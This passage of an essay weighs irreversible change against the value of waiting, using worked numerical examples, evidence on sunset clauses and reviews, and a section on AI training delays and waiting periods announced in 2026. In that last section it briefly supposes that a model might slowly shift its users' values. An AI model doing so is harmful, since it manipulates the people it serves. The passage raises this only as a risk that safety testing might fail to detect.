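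Some losses may not fit on any of these scales. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) separates the loss of options from the loss of something unique, such as a species of tiger. People who mourn a species don't value it the way they value money, even if they would accept some price for the risk of losing it. Sunstein thinks the loss of options justifies paying a premium for flexibility, while uniqueness calls for a certain way of thinking but doesn't by itself justify any policy. The end of a way of life involves both kinds of loss, so an assessor who enters it as −60 should also describe what would disappear.

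### The case against delay

In an Overcoming Bias post, Hanson makes the strongest case against the long reflection. He argues that small local choices tend to go in the same direction, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. He regards this as normal. To prevent it for centuries, he says, a world government would have to interfere in daily life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics.

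The delay would also change the people meant to do the reflecting. They would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every attempt, and the delay might last forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who could sustain a philosophy project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

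MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of its values. Hanson expects such institutions to make values converge faster. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, so he expects little from centuries of it. He suspects that many people who want to restrain competition really want to protect today's values, because they fear those values would lose.

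A long delay could also mean stagnation. People test their ideas partly by building things, trading, and leaving badly run places. In an economy that has stopped growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and people may use moral arguments to take from each other. Some of the harm from delay is also irreversible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

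Sunstein makes the more general point that irreversible losses may lie on every side of a decision. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear reactors, and money spent on cleaner factories can't be recovered. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that a strong rule against taking risks is paralysing because it forbids inaction as well as action.

Ord and MacAskill can answer part of this. Ord wants only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warns that a world government could itself lock in bad values. MacAskill wants more political experiments and cultural diversity during the reflection, which would not be stagnation. But neither answer addresses Hanson's first objection. If governments block only the dramatic steps, such as settling other star systems, small choices will keep closing off options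 in the meantime.

Hanson seems right that nobody could keep everything reversible for centuries, and that trying would be dangerous. But he allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time, and the case for doing that is much better. Sunstein's objection can then be included in the calculation as a probability p that the country loses the opportunity to adopt the AI mediators while it waits. Waiting is then worth 30(1 − p), which is still better than adopting now unless p is above about 47 per cent.

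A delay can itself be hard to reverse. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would scare investors away for a long time. The argument is speculative, but people who propose a delay should say how it would end. A delay that expires on a fixed date unless a majority renews it removes the veto that worries Hanson.

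### Learning before control becomes expensive

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, called Collingridge's dilemma, also applies to new norms and laws.

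Suppose a change has a hidden fault, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody discovers it. Reversing the change costs 10 at first, the cost grows by 10 per cent a year, and the government can afford 20. The government can then afford to reverse the change for seven years, which gives it a 52 per cent chance of discovering the fault in time. If the cost grew by only 5 per cent a year, it would have 14 years and a 77 per cent chance. If the yearly chance of discovery doubled to 20 per cent, it would have a 79 per cent chance within the original seven years. Halving the growth in cost and doubling the yearly chance of discovery therefore help about equally, and doing both raises the chance of discovering the fault in time to 96 per cent.

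Institutions may respond slowly even after someone has found the fault. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments dealing with AI to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello.

Waiting may also teach people nothing. Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn doesn't depend on whether they develop the land. That is reasonable for wild maize, because botanists can study it while the forest stands. But people may not find out what AI mediators do to family life until some families have used them for years. If the country has no neighbour to learn from, waiting is worth 6 and adopting now is worth 16.

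A trial does better than either. Suppose that a tenth of the country adopts the system, and that this reveals the result for everyone. The trial earns 1 in the first year. If the result is good, the whole country gains 50, and if it is bad, only the tenth suffers, at a cost of 6. The expected value is

1 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 6 = 28.6

This is nearly as good as learning for free from a neighbour. But the trial is better for the country than adopting the system everywhere at once only if the chance that it reveals the answer is above 42 per cent.

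### What each safeguard preserves

Safeguards preserve different things, so one of them can work perfectly while a society loses what another would have kept.

| Safeguard | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry clause | A date on which the change ends unless people renew it | Legislators renew it out of habit, or dependants outvote everyone else |
| Staged trial | The old arrangement in most places, and a chance to learn | It is too short or too small to show the effects that matter |
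| Maintained alternative | People who can still live the old way and judge the new one | Its members leave, or it becomes a show for visitors |
| Reserved territory | Room for latecomers | Governments open it once it becomes valuable |
| Review against a fixed baseline | Knowledge of how far things have moved | Reviewers have no power to act, or stop looking closely |

The best evidence is on expiry clauses, and it is mixed. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times, until they lapsed in 2020. Ballotpedia's *Agency dynamics* cites the law professor Emily Berman, who argued in 2013 that expiry clauses in counterterrorism laws entrench strong security measures, even though they are meant to prevent this.

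Most temporary laws may do better than that. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) studied temporary laws in the Israeli parliament, where their share of new laws rose from about 3.5 per cent in the first parliament to 15.4 per cent in the nineteenth. Most of them had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures routinely renew such laws, though some may have dealt with problems that ended anyway. Laws that give some people an interest in renewal are harder cases. Gersen, a legal scholar who studied laws passed after September 2001, warns that temporary legislation has a "political dark side", but thinks it should be the rule in some areas.

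An expiry clause can also lead a legislature to pass a law it would otherwise reject. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, suggest that such clauses make it easier for parties to compromise, and cite earlier research that bills containing them are more likely to pass. That is an advantage if the law is good. But Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) find that these clauses are often badly drafted and may not lead to a serious review. Legislators may pass a law without examining it closely because they expect a later review, which then turns out to be perfunctory.

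In the voting model for repeal, 80 per cent of the people who don't depend on a rule vote against it. If a simple majority can either repeal or renew the rule, an expiry clause only guarantees that a vote takes place. The rule still becomes safe when dependants exceed 37.5 per cent of voters, as it would without the clause. If renewal needed a two-thirds majority, the rule would lapse at any renewal vote held before dependants reached about 58 per cent. With dependants starting at 4 per cent of voters and growing by 20 per cent a year, the rule would take 15 years to become safe instead of 12.

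The date of the review therefore matters more than the majority. The Mercatus Center reports that American states usually schedule reviews of this kind every four to twelve years. With the same growth, dependants would make up about 8 per cent of voters after four years and 36 per cent after twelve, when repeal would be barely possible.

Reviews also become less effective with repetition. The Archbridge Institute thinks that the early American reviews probably removed the least useful agencies, and that the remaining ones then learned how to survive as the process became routine. Comparing each agency with a fixed baseline would help. A review could also take place before the change. Under America's National Environmental Policy Act, agencies must describe any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve, and courts have required them to do this before making the commitment.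 A similar statement for a new law or AI system could name the skills, customs and alternatives it might eliminate. The statement would cost little, but it couldn't prevent officials from going ahead with the change.

Antarctica is a good example of reserved territory. A treaty protocol signed in 1991 bans mining there. The ban has no expiry date, but from 2048 any of the countries with voting rights can call a conference to review it. The ban has held so far, but mining there would hardly have been profitable. It will face a harder test if minerals become scarce or the ice retreats.

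Maintaining an alternative serves the same purpose as Mill's experiments of living, and it is the only safeguard in the table that preserves people who can judge the change without having been shaped by it. If one region keeps its human mediators, people there won't be neutral about the new system, because their own way of life has shaped them, but their verdict won't be a product of that system. This is a reason to fund an alternative even when it seems a less efficient way to run a service.

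### The AI delays of 2026

Anthropic has begun to test whether a developer can learn more by waiting. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

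Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making later models more capable. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. This would slow the loop in which AI systems help build their successors.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues during the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if developers kept to them throughout, since they would apply to each new model.

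| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They explain that the effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

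These figures measure how much later the dangers arrive, not how much anyone learns. Engineers who need six weeks to secure a data centre get the full six weeks before training begins, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they would have. But people who need more time to study how advanced AI affects institutions, or to pass a law about it, gain only those three days. The delay therefore helps Anthropic's own security much more than it helps society change course.

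How much people can learn also depends on how long the effects take to appear. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period during which developers would use a new model only for testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to surface, such as those that arise when many AI systems work together. Even 90 days would be far too short to show whether a model was slowly shifting its users' values, or whether an office had lost the ability to work without it. Finding that out would take years of follow-up, which would have to continue after release.

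Critics want a much longer delay. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, returns to his earlier comparison of AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

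Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. The first reason matters for option value because a company that waits alone keeps its own options open, but not society's if a rival goes ahead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by employees of AI companies, says that society may need the option to buy time but lacks the technical and political tools to do so. If so, those tools are worth paying for now, even for people who think it is too early to use them.

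Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell whether it will learn anything from the six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic could answer this by stating in advance which test results would make it wait longer, and publishing in January what it found and which decisions changed.
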